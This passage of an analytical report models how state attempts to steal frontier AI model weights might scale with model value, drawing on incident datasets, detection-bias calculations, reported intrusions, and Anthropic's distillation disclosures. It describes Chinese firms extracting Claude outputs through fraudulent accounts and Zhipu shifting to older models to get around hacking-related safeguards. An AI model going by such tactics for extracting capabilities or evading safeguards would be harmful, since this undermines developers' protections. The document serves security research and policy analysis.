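The largest effect in Klovak's thesis comes from armed conflict. Country pairs using force against each other have over 760 times as many cyber operations as other pairs. Moving from a narrow to a broad base of support for the regime is associated with 74 per cent fewer unprovoked operations against the same target. This fits *Democracy and cyberconflict* (Hunter, Albert and colleagues, 2022), which covered 143 states from 2005 to 2013 and, according to Klovak, found that democracies attack less. But four attacker–victim pairs account for 154 of the 398 operations in the thesis, and without China, Russia and Iran the effect of the base of support is no longer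 statistically significant.

Other studies relate attacks to the attacker's capability. Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, studies pairs of rivals between 2000 and 2016 and finds that cyber capabilities are associated with more attacks. The study uses logistic regressions, which model whether an operation happens rather than how many happen. American University's *William Akoto, Cyber Conflict as Statecraft* (2026) summarises a study of incidents from 2000 to 2020, which found that sustained hacking is unlikely among states with low or middling capability but rises sharply among the most capable. Akoto attributes this to the fixed costs of building dedicated cyber units. Fixed costs can also produce a jump in Ebel and Mitra's model. States that cross the threshold rarely go back, whereas under all four candidate curves a fall in value would reverse the effect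 of a rise. But this threshold is in the attacker's capability, so it matters mainly for states that haven't yet built such units.

*International trade and cyber conflict* (Akoto, 2021) is the nearest thing to a study of target value. It uses trade to infer how far a state lags behind others in proprietary information. Countries that exchange different kinds of goods, such as oil for aircraft, have more state-sponsored attacks, while trade within the same industry, such as cars for cars, is associated with fewer. Both effects are non-monotonic, meaning that they don't run in one direction throughout. Trade is probably not a clean measure of the value of foreign secrets, because Akoto also finds that states with a heavy concentration of high-tech industry spy more, which suggests that the ability to use stolen technology matters along with the need for it. If trade were a clean measure, these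 results would contradict all four candidate curves, which never fall as value rises.

Schulze and Erdle, in *What Motivates Cyberattacks*, a 2026 conference paper, look at the cost side. They ask whether cyber operations become more common when more software flaws become public, since flaws make attacks easier. Their study measures correlations between yearly totals, without a regression. From 2000 to 2024 the number of disclosed flaws has a correlation of 0.85 with EuRepoC's incidents, and from 2005 it has a correlation of 0.62 with the Council's. Two series that both grow over time will usually correlate, and the pattern falls apart over shorter periods:

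| Period | Flaws and the Council's incidents | Flaws and EuRepoC's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| 2010–2014 | About 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 2015–2019 | 0.91 | −0.72 |
| 2020–2024 | −0.77 | 0.90 |

The calculations use logarithms of the yearly totals. Each figure is based on five data points, so no single figure is strong evidence. But in two consecutive periods, the datasets give strong correlations with opposite signs. Schulze and Erdle suggest several reasons, including that only EuRepoC counts attacks by non-state groups and that states use methods that don't need published flaws.

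They also compare the direction of year-to-year changes, which removes much of the shared trend. Their best result is for non-state attackers with a one-year delay, where flaws and incidents move in the same direction 62 per cent of the time. That figure is consistent with 13 matches in 21 years, and a fair coin would land heads at least 13 times in 21 throws about 19 per cent of the time.

### How much data would settle it

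A direct count of attempts against one developer would avoid most of these problems, and it might not need to be long. Suppose that the convex model 2v² from the running example is true, and that an analyst has one year of data each at v = 1, 2 and 3, sees every attempt, and wants to know whether the linear model 2v could be true instead. The usual measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the observed data. If the true Poisson rate is λ and the rival model predicts μ, the true model's expected advantage is

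λ ln(λ/μ) − λ + μ

At v = 1 both models predict two attempts, so the advantage is zero. At v = 2 it is 8 ln 2 − 4, or 1.5, and at v = 3 it is 18 ln 3 − 12, or 7.8. The total is 9.3, so the data would typically be about e^9.3, or 11,000, times more probable under the convex model than under the linear one.

If the analyst detects only 10 per cent of attempts, every observed rate falls tenfold. The advantage also falls tenfold, to 0.93, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. With full detection, an analyst who picks the more likely model would be wrong 2 to 3 per cent of the time. With 10 per cent detection, the error rate rises to 29 per cent if the convex model is true and 23 per cent if the linear model is true.

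The same calculation for the other curves, each against the linear model, shows how much depends on the size of the rise:

| True model | Attempts at v = 1, 2, 3 | Likelihood ratio, all detected | Likelihood ratio, 10% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex (square) | 2, 8, 18 | 11,000 | 2.5 |
| Convex (exponential) | 2, 5.4, 14.8 | 120 | 1.6 |
| Threshold | 2, 2, 12 | 19 | 1.3 |
| Step change | 2, 2, 30 | 65 billion | 12 |

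Only the step change is very noticeable in the incident data at 10 per cent, because it raises attempts to 30, far above the six that the linear model predicts.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the analyst already knows today's attack rate and the detection rate. An analyst who has to estimate the starting point from the same three years could fit a steeper line of 4.7, 9.3 and 14 attempts, which isn't far from the convex model's 2, 8 and 18. With full detection, the convex model's advantage over that line is only 1.6, a likelihood ratio of about 5. With 10 per cent detection, the analyst would need almost sixty years at each value to regain an advantage of 9.3.

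Bunching of incidents weakens the evidence further. If the variance of the counts were three times the mean, which is roughly what Klovak finds in DCID, the advantage of 9.3 would shrink to about 3.

### How detection can create a false curve

So far the detection rate has been low but steady. If it changes with value, it alters the shape of the recorded curve, and more data won't correct the error. Suppose true attempts follow the linear model 2v, and the detection rate is 0.1v because developers of more valuable models watch their networks more closely. Recorded attempts are then

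2v × 0.1v = 0.2v²

At v = 1, 2 and 3 the analyst records an average of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.8 attempts a year. The square model with steady 10 per cent detection gives the same averages, so no test on the counts alone could distinguish the two explanations, however many years it covered.

A convex rise in attacks can also look linear in incident data. States may send more skilled teams after more valuable models, and those teams are harder to detect. If true attempts are 2v² and the detection rate is 0.1/v, recorded attempts are 0.2v, a straight line. A sudden improvement in monitoring can also produce a step in the record with no change in the attack rate.

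Detection has certainly changed over time. The April release of EuRepoC (2023) had 1,643 incidents since the start of 2000, or about 70 a year, whereas Bendiek and colleagues count 583 operations outside the European Union in 2024 alone. Hacking has surely increased, but so has the effort to collect reports of it. EuRepoC also favours incidents that enter the policy debate, which creates a similar problem for AI. As frontier models become more important to governments, a break-in that would have gone unnoticed in 2020 will draw statements and sanctions, and so enter the dataset.

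The same doubt applies to several of the regressions. *Neorealist Analysis of Security Dilemma in Cyberspace* (2024), a preprint, finds that countries become more likely targets as they build up their cyber security. *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, a dissertation with data from 1990 to 2011, finds that they also become more likely targets as their GDP per head and armed forces grow. Attackers may prefer such targets, but countries with more money and better security also discover more of the attacks on them. Klovak's concave response to GDP per head would then be even flatter if every operation were visible.

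Some attackers are also easier to see than others. Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp warn in *2024 Cyber Activity Balance* that EuRepoC probably undercounts Chinese-linked operations against EU members, partly because public reports don't always identify the countries affected. Chinese groups work hard to stay hidden, whereas pro-Russian activists advertise attacks that take a website down for an hour, and the press covers these attacks heavily. Incident data would probably undercount thefts of model weights in the same way as the Chinese operations.

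### Partial remedies

A security company that watched the same customers with the same tools for years would have a steadier detection rate than a project that keeps adding news sources. No company keeps its tools unchanged for that long, but a company could rerun its old detection rules on new data and count only the incidents those rules catch.

Comparing sectors helps correct for changes that affect all of them, such as better detection. The cyber events database run by CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, records the victim's industry and the type of attacker, though it takes attributions from its sources without checking them. Suppose recorded state attacks on AI developers rise from 2 to 12 a year while those on drug companies rise from 10 to 20. If the true rate for drug companies hasn't changed, detection has doubled, and attacks on AI developers have tripled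 instead of rising sixfold. This estimate is too high if AI developers have improved their monitoring faster than drug companies have, or if states have moved hackers from drug companies to AI developers, since the true rate for drug companies would then have fallen.

Late discovery needs a different correction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* describes quarterly updates that add newly public incidents and revise old entries, so the most recent years are always the least complete. Suppose 40 per cent of operations become public within one year, 70 per cent within two and 90 per cent within three. True counts of 2, 8 and 18 in three successive years would appear as 1.8, 5.6 and 7.2, and a convex curve would seem to level off. Counting only operations that became public within a year gives 0.8, 3.2 and 7.2, which restores the convex shape.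 But this correction works only if the speed of discovery stays constant, and Bund and colleagues find that the time from a break-in to public attribution has fallen continuously since 2020.

Investigators who find an intruder long after a break-in can often use old logs to assign it to the right year, if the developer has kept the logs. Attribution can take longer than discovery. Russian military hackers broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, and Estonia didn't officially name them until September 2024.

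Analysts can estimate the detection rate from two overlapping investigations, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a developer's security team finds six intrusions in a year, a government agency working separately finds five, and three are on both lists. The agency found half of the team's six, so it probably finds about half of all intrusions, and the total is about ten. Eight of those are on at least one list, so the combined detection rate is about 80%. If the team and the agency miss the same stealthy operations, as seems likely with the best state hackers, the true total is higher.

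Change-point tests look for a date when the rate of recorded attempts shifted, so they best suit the step-change model. In the running example, the step raises the rate from 2 to 30 attempts a year, or from 0.2 to 3 recorded attempts with 10 per cent detection. An analyst who declares a step after any year with two or more recorded attempts would have an 80 per cent chance of catching it within a year. The chance of a false alarm is under 2 per cent in any one year but about 16 per cent over ten years, so a test that searches many dates needs a stricter standard than one that checks a date chosen in advance. A steep convex rise or a new monitoring system could also lead the analyst to declare a step. If the monitoring system is the cause, investigators who search the older logs with the new tools should find earlier intrusions that the developer missed.

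## What has been observed at AI developers

The public record of incidents at AI developers is much shorter than the incident databases, which cover every kind of victim, and very little of it concerns state intrusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and nothing made public since appears to change that for any frontier developer. The record since then consists of a state campaign against research institutions, the conviction of one insider, some criminal extortion and a very large amount of distillation.

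No theft has been confirmed, which puts a loose upper limit on pλ, the expected number of successful attempts per developer per year. Suppose that five developers have each been worth stealing from for three years, or 15 developer-years in total. If pλ were 0.2, the chance of no thefts in that time would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent, so pλ is probably lower than that. But this assumes that every theft becomes public. If only one in ten does, the limit rises to 2, which excludes almost no realistic values of pλ.

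### State intrusion

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's security research team, reported that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups. The term refers to skilled, patient hackers, most of whom work for states. If Google noticed one in ten attempts on a given developer, its chance of seeing none in a year would be 82 per cent at a rate of two attempts a year, and 5 per cent at thirty. The report is therefore some evidence against a very high attack rate, but it is too weak to distinguish two attempts a year from five. It may also leave out break-ins to a developer's ordinary office network, where research secrets could be easier to find.

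Google's next relevant report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on 8 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. They went beyond AI labs and frontier companies to organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. That wording implies that AI labs were also targets, but the example of a state-sponsored group is UNC6508, a Chinese group whose known victims are research institutions.

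Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, describe those victims as national, state and private medical organisations in North America, including hospitals, academic centres, military health institutions, professional bodies and health regulators. CP24's *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) notes that Google didn't name any of them.

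In September 2023, the hackers broke into a server at one medical research institution. The server ran REDCap, software that researchers use for surveys and databases. Three months later they installed malware that recorded passwords as people logged in. They waited more than a year before using stolen passwords to take over an administrator's account. They then set up an email rule, with the misspelled name "Patroit", that secretly sent a Gmail account copies of any messages matching a list of terms. The activity continued until November 2025.

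The list covered military strategy, operations in the Indo-Pacific, uncrewed vehicles, offensive hacking programmes and medical research as well as AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes the campaign as specifically targeting proprietary AI research, which is narrower than the account by Whitsell and colleagues. The hackers looked for AI material in places they had probably entered for other reasons.

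One search term was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that broke out in the Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025. The hackers probably added the term because of the outbreak. If so, they changed what they were collecting within months, at a victim they had entered almost two years earlier. A count of attempts would show one entry in 2023 and no response to the outbreak. States that come to value AI more could likewise take more of it from networks they are already inside, without changing λ.

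Outsiders also learned of the first known break-in only 33 months after it happened, from Google's report. If a state had broken into an AI developer when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same delay would keep the break-in secret until November 2028. A related problem is that the September report describes a rise in the second quarter of 2026 but uses as its example a campaign that began in 2023.

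Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian state group that Microsoft used to call Nobelium. They used Claude at every stage of their operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent days taking it apart. So at least one state group wanted applied AI badly enough to steal it, but Anthropic's description of the targets includes no frontier AI developer. That absence is weak evidence about Russian priorities, because Anthropic saw the operation only through the group's use of Claude, and a group planning to steal from Anthropic would have good reason to use another company's model.

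Better AI also makes state operations harder to recognise. Anthropic's investigators no longer treat sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an attack, because individuals can now run campaigns that until recently needed several skilled operators. Outsiders usually have to infer an operation's RAND class from its quality. An analyst who still counted every sophisticated break-in as OC4 would therefore record more state attempts each year even if states' behaviour had not changed.

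### Insiders and criminals

On 29 January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI technology for the benefit of China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the documents concerned AI chip technology and that Ding wanted to build a startup in China.

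This is the best-established case in the record, because a jury heard the evidence, but its place in λ is doubtful. Under American law, a theft is economic espionage if the thief intends it to benefit a foreign government or knows that it will, even if the thief takes no orders from that government. Ding also didn't need to break in, because Google had hired him in 2019. The Soviet sources at Los Alamos likewise got their opportunity from jobs they already held. An analyst might give insiders a separate rate that depends on the number of employees with access.

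Criminals have stolen AI models, but none is known to be a frontier model. Google's September report describes several extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE reports that one healthcare organisation lost drug research and a proprietary model to a group that threatened to publish both. @IT's Japanese article *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes another case, in which thieves took source code, prompts, model scripts and credentials from a company that makes AI for generating media.

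Extortionists care about what the victim will pay to keep a model private, so their attack rate could rise or fall even if a state's interest doesn't change. They could still make a state's attacks cheaper. Infosecurity Magazine describes a group, UNC6780, that plants malicious code in widely used software packages, collects passwords and keys for AI tools, and sells them to other criminals. If a state bought such access, its cost per attempt, c, would fall, and the break-in would probably be recorded as a crime rather than a state attack.

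### The distillation figures

Distillation is the only activity against AI developers whose volume anyone has published. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is roughly one request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

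Anthropic next accused Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the count as 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since its February disclosure and gave volumes for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
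|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not stated; disclosed in February | Over 16 million | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
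| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice, but they still allow an estimate of growth. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the first count took place in May and early June, the other 122 million must have come between 6 June and the end of July. That averages at least 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate, and the daily peak was nearly 3 million. But Anthropic may have learned to recognise Alibaba traffic that it had missed in the spring, in which case the true growth was smaller.

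The comparison between February and September is even less exact. The September volumes add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure, but February's count has no dates and could cover a few weeks or a year. Google's September report mentions one distillation campaign of more than 100 million prompts against its own models, according to @IT, but gives no series that would show the rate of growth.

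The choice of unit matters just as much. Suppose Claude's strategic value doubled between the two disclosures, and an analyst fits the power curve λ₀vᵏ. Counting exchanges gives an exponent k of 3.6, which is strongly convex. Counting companies, which rose from three to seven, gives 1.2, which is close to linear. Counting accounts gives almost zero, because Alibaba's spring campaign alone used over 25,000 accounts, about as many as all three companies combined in February. At its summer peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from just over 3,500 accounts.

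Even exchanges differ in what they represent. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the conversations for training. Their volumes would then depend partly on how many people used their products. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up answers it had already extracted. SenseTime bought transcripts from third parties that had logged other people's conversations, so its distillation may have added no requests.

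### What the agencies add, and the missing replies

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, endorse the accusation in a joint advisory and extend it to other developers. They argue that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data. They also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model line, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

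The advisory lists the models each company targeted but not the volume of activity against each one, which a fit by model generation would need. Some of its dates also can't be right. The agencies place DeepSeek's activity between late 2024 and mid-2025 but include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-3, which was years out of date, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, so companies evidently query some models for reasons other than their strategic value.

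The Chinese government's likely awareness of the campaigns is a long way from ordering them.

None of the published accusations includes a substantive answer from the accused companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story about the September report, contains no response from Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek or Xiaomi. The evidence therefore comes from one side. Anthropic has a commercial interest and also a political one, since it campaigns for export controls and argues that distillation undermines them. It says it identified the companies in February from internet addresses, account data and infrastructure, and that other firms confirmed some of the findings. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits.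 The claim that large campaigns took place seems well supported, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked the volumes.

### Whether the growth says anything about states

These volumes are nearly useless as a measure of state attack rates. Companies ran the campaigns, and each extra request costs very little, whereas an OC4 operation takes a team months and risks exposure. Anthropic has also strengthened its detection this year and now tries to trace accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one, so it should be attributing more of the traffic than before.

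The volume of exchanges depends on the distiller's training needs as well as on Claude's value. Anthropic matched the timing of MiniMax's campaign to MiniMax's product plans. It also found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. The last 50 million exchanges may therefore have added little, and a company could have sent them simply because they were cheap.

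When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This was a fast response to value, but it shifted effort between targets, as in the logit model, and did not necessarily increase total effort. A chart of attacks on the older model alone would have shown them falling by nearly half in a day, even though that model's capability had not changed.

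Zhipu, by contrast, first tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, but the safeguards spoiled the results, so it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A more valuable model thus received less of the traffic because it was harder to attack. If states choose the same way, the developer with the best model won't necessarily face the most attempts, and one developer's better security may lead attackers to target a competitor instead.

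### A substitute for theft, or a sign of demand

Distillation reduces what a break-in would add. If it recovers a share δ of a model's value, theft gains the state only (1 − δ)G, and Ebel and Mitra's formula for the best number of attempts becomes

y\* = ln[(1 − δ)(G/c)a] / a

With a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt and a G/c of 80, a state with no access to distillation makes 27.5 attempts. The state makes 14 if distillation recovers half the value, and none if it recovers more than about three-quarters.

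A constant δ raises the value at which the state starts attacking and lowers the number of attempts by the same amount at every value above that point, so the slope there doesn't change. Distillation flattens the curve only if δ rises as models improve, so that copying captures a growing share of what there is to gain.

If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, distillation helped produce a near-frontier model that Moonshot then planned to give away. State hackers already use open models. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects UNC6508 of running them inside other organisations' hacked cloud accounts, where no AI company can monitor the requests. Stolen frontier weights would offer the same privacy with more capability, but the group can evidently do some of its work without them.

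Distillation seems to recover the least capability in the areas intelligence agencies would value most, such as hacking. Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models in government hacking tests, and Zhipu failed to get past Fable's protections in that field. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts on Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. For an unreleased model, δ is close to zero. If developers keep more of their strongest models private, δ will fall as value rises, and the attack curve will become steeper.

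Blocking distillation could also cause a jump in attacks. At G/c = 80, a state that recovers 80 per cent of the value through distillation makes no attempts to break in. If the developer shuts distillation down completely, the state's best number of attempts rises to 27.5, although the model hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and a real state would need time to prepare. So far, distillation has also proved hard to cut off. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's main pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

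The rival view is that distillation is an early sign of demand that later leads to theft. A distilled model usually remains weaker than the original, and the original's answers don't reveal how its developer trained it. A company that has built its training process around another firm's model knows exactly what it still lacks. It also has the engineers and chips to use a stolen method, which many intelligence agencies don't. In China, such a company could hire existing contract hackers to break in.

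Both views could be partly right, but they imply different timing for break-ins. If distillation replaces theft, break-ins should rise after developers make copying harder. If distillation signals demand, break-ins should rise as it grows, even where copying remains easy. Anthropic's distillation volumes cover only a few months and have no matching count of break-ins, so they can't be used to test either prediction.

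### The data that would make a fit possible

The necessary records probably exist, but no single organisation is likely to hold all of them.

| Data | Likely holders | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by date of entry, with the best internal model at that time | Developers' security teams and the firms they hire after a break-in | Attack rate at several levels of capability |
| How each attempt came to light, and which systems had monitoring | Developers and their cloud providers | Detection rate |
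| Evidence of who was responsible | Intelligence agencies, the FBI and large security companies | Separating states from criminals |
| Weekly distillation volumes, with the dates of bans and new safeguards | Developers | Testing substitution |
| Planned operations and the reasons for choosing targets | The attacking states, and any agency spying on them | Perceived value and cost |

In counts by model generation, an attempt belongs to the generation that was current or expected when the operation began, even if a new model comes out while the intruder is already inside. Totals across all of a developer's models are also necessary, or a shift from one model to another, like MiniMax's, will look like a decline.

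Pooling developers' counts would make it much easier to distinguish the models. In the earlier example, one developer's data gave the convex model a log-likelihood advantage of only 1.6 over a steeper straight line. Five developers with full detection, facing independent attempts on the same curve, would raise the advantage to 8, a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to 1. If they detected only 10 per cent of attempts, the ratio would be just over 2 to 1. Pooling would also help less if campaigns hit several developers at once, because those attempts wouldn't be independent.

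Developers have reason to keep such counts private, since the figures could alarm customers and reveal to attackers which operations went unnoticed. Developers could instead give the counts to a government agency or another trusted body that published only totals. The NSA, CISA and FBI already recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers share information about distillation, and they could share information about attempted break-ins in the same way.

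## What experts assume and how to elicit a curve from them

Forecasters and policymakers have no counts of attempts, so they rely on judgement. Several published documents make assumptions about how states will behave as AI models improve, but none gives a number of attempts per year at different levels of capability. Researchers have a procedure for getting such numbers from experts for a related problem, hackers' use of AI, and it could work here with some changes.

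### Curves implied by forecasts

The AI 2027 scenario has the most detailed assumptions. In Dean's security forecast, China steals the weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027. By then the leading American developer can reliably stop OC3 operations but not OC4 ones. "Reliably" means a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attempt to steal the weights within two months.

One successful theft is consistent with different attack rates. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the first success takes twenty attempts on average, compared with two if the chance is 50 per cent.

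Dean's staffing figures are more useful for judging the shape of the curve. Dean assumes that in 2024 about 0.5 per cent of the 1,000 employees with access to the developer's important secrets were leaking them, either as spies or under coercion. That is roughly the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important staff. In the forecast, the share peaks at 1 per cent in 2026. The number of people with access also doubles, so the number of leakers rises from about 5 to about 20. The developer then limits access to 200 people and later to 100, and the last spy loses access in August 2027.

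The number of leakers therefore rises and falls, but Dean assumes that China tries harder throughout, with effort "spiking" during the lockdown. The implied attack rate keeps climbing and probably steepens, which would fit the convex or the threshold model. An analyst who used the number of leakers to measure attempts would conclude instead that the attack rate falls in 2027.

Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at workshops, asking among other things whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean reports a strong consensus, and takes it as a sign that current security is far from able to stop a state. But the probability of theft depends on both the attack rate and the chance that an attack succeeds, p. Even if everyone had put the probability of theft at exactly 90 per cent, that would tell us only that the expected number of successful thefts by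 2030 is 2.3. Any of the four curves could produce that total with a suitable p.

A jump is easier to find in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect great powers to sabotage any rival's project that looks likely to achieve a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

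Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on a developer's workplace messages, staff devices and buildings. The next rung, beyond what they call the covert sabotage threshold, includes stealing model weights and secretly spoiling training runs. Open cyberattacks on data centres come next, then physical strikes, then wider hostilities. This suggests an attack rate with a background level of spying and a step up when any rival decides that the project "poses an unacceptable risk".

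A belief about where a project is heading triggers the step, so a budget announcement could set it off without any new model. The motive also differs from the one v measures. A state that wants to wreck a training run gains by stopping the model, and may have no use for a copy. Its operation would still count as an attempt if it entered the developer's systems, so such attempts could multiply without any change in v.

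The historical evidence for this prediction is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI with Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government can evidently be alarmed enough by a rival's project to plan an attack and still not carry it out. If deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, governments will keep their projects below the level that provokes sabotage, so the jump might never appear in attack counts.

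Less formal expert opinion suggests that the curve rises but doesn't establish its shape. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty experts. Participants worried that developers' security lagged behind the growing strategic value of model weights. Many argued that a stolen model could help even a competitor that seemed close behind, contrary to the view that a small lead leaves little worth stealing. Several also worried about groups and countries that can't train a frontier model but could turn a stolen one into a weapon. If such countries began attacking one after another, the total attack rate could become convex, as in the earlier example of eight states with different entry points. The roundtable produced no estimate of how many such countries there might be.

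### Thresholds set for administration

AI developers' safety policies contain thresholds too. Anthropic describes its original 2023 policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, if a model exceeded a certain capability level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out what the company thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold, though Anthropic doesn't promise to do all of it alone. Developers should guard against opportunistic theft when a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. They would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop OC4 operations, when a model could help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. The same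 applies to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubled the pace of AI progress.

The recommended security rises in steps because each threshold marks a capability at which a stolen model could do much more harm. A company also needs a clear line so that its staff know when to act, even if the risk rises gradually. The policy doesn't imply that state attacks will jump at the same points.

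The policy's history shows how little these lines depend on attackers, since presumably no foreign intelligence agency changed its plans on the dates of the revisions. According to Anthropic (2026), a revision in May 2025 excluded all state-compromised insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to cover, whereas the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated ones. Version 3.1 clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for new weapons.

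An administrative threshold could still create a real threshold in the attack rate. If a developer's security improves sharply when a model crosses the administrative threshold, p falls, and attackers may respond by trying more often or by giving up. A public statement that a model has crossed it also shows every foreign agency that the developer considers the model unusually dangerous. But both effects would be consequences of the policy, so an analyst can't use the policy as independent evidence that the attack rate will jump.

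### SaferAI's method

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a procedure for turning AI capability into estimates of risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage.
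3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose benchmarks that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factors change as AI gets better.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

Multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year gives an attack rate, so the method estimates a kind of λ as a function of capability.

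The fifth step uses individual tasks instead of benchmark scores, because an expert would find it hard to say what a score of 60 per cent means for a gang of criminals. The organisers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five, from easy to hard. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one.

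Each task then represents a level of capability. For each level, experts imagine a model that solves that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They infer what else the model could do, then estimate the factor for attackers with full access to it.

The experts answer through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their reasons with a moderator and answer again alone. The organisers combine the second set of answers mathematically.

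The experts don't have to agree. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. The paper's pilot shows why clear wording matters. The organisers had to leave out two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question, and only seven experts answered every question.

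The last part of the mapping is interpolation, which fills in the values between the five levels. In the pilot, experts estimated a criminal gang's chance of creating and deploying working malware. The baseline was 25 per cent without AI, and the estimates rose to between 40 and 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The organisers fitted a continuous curve to the mean estimate at each level, which gives a rough value for any model between levels.

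To carry the uncertainty through to the final result, Murray and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers and draw from these distributions repeatedly. Each draw takes all its factors from the same expert, so it never combines one expert's view that there will be many weak attackers with another's view that there will be a few strong ones.

### Where the experts disagreed

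*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine scenarios. Human experts worked on only one, a ransomware attack by an OC3 gang on a small company. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Covering all ten factors at all five levels would have required 50 estimates per expert in each round, so the organisers skipped any factor whose probability was already at least 85 per cent without AI.

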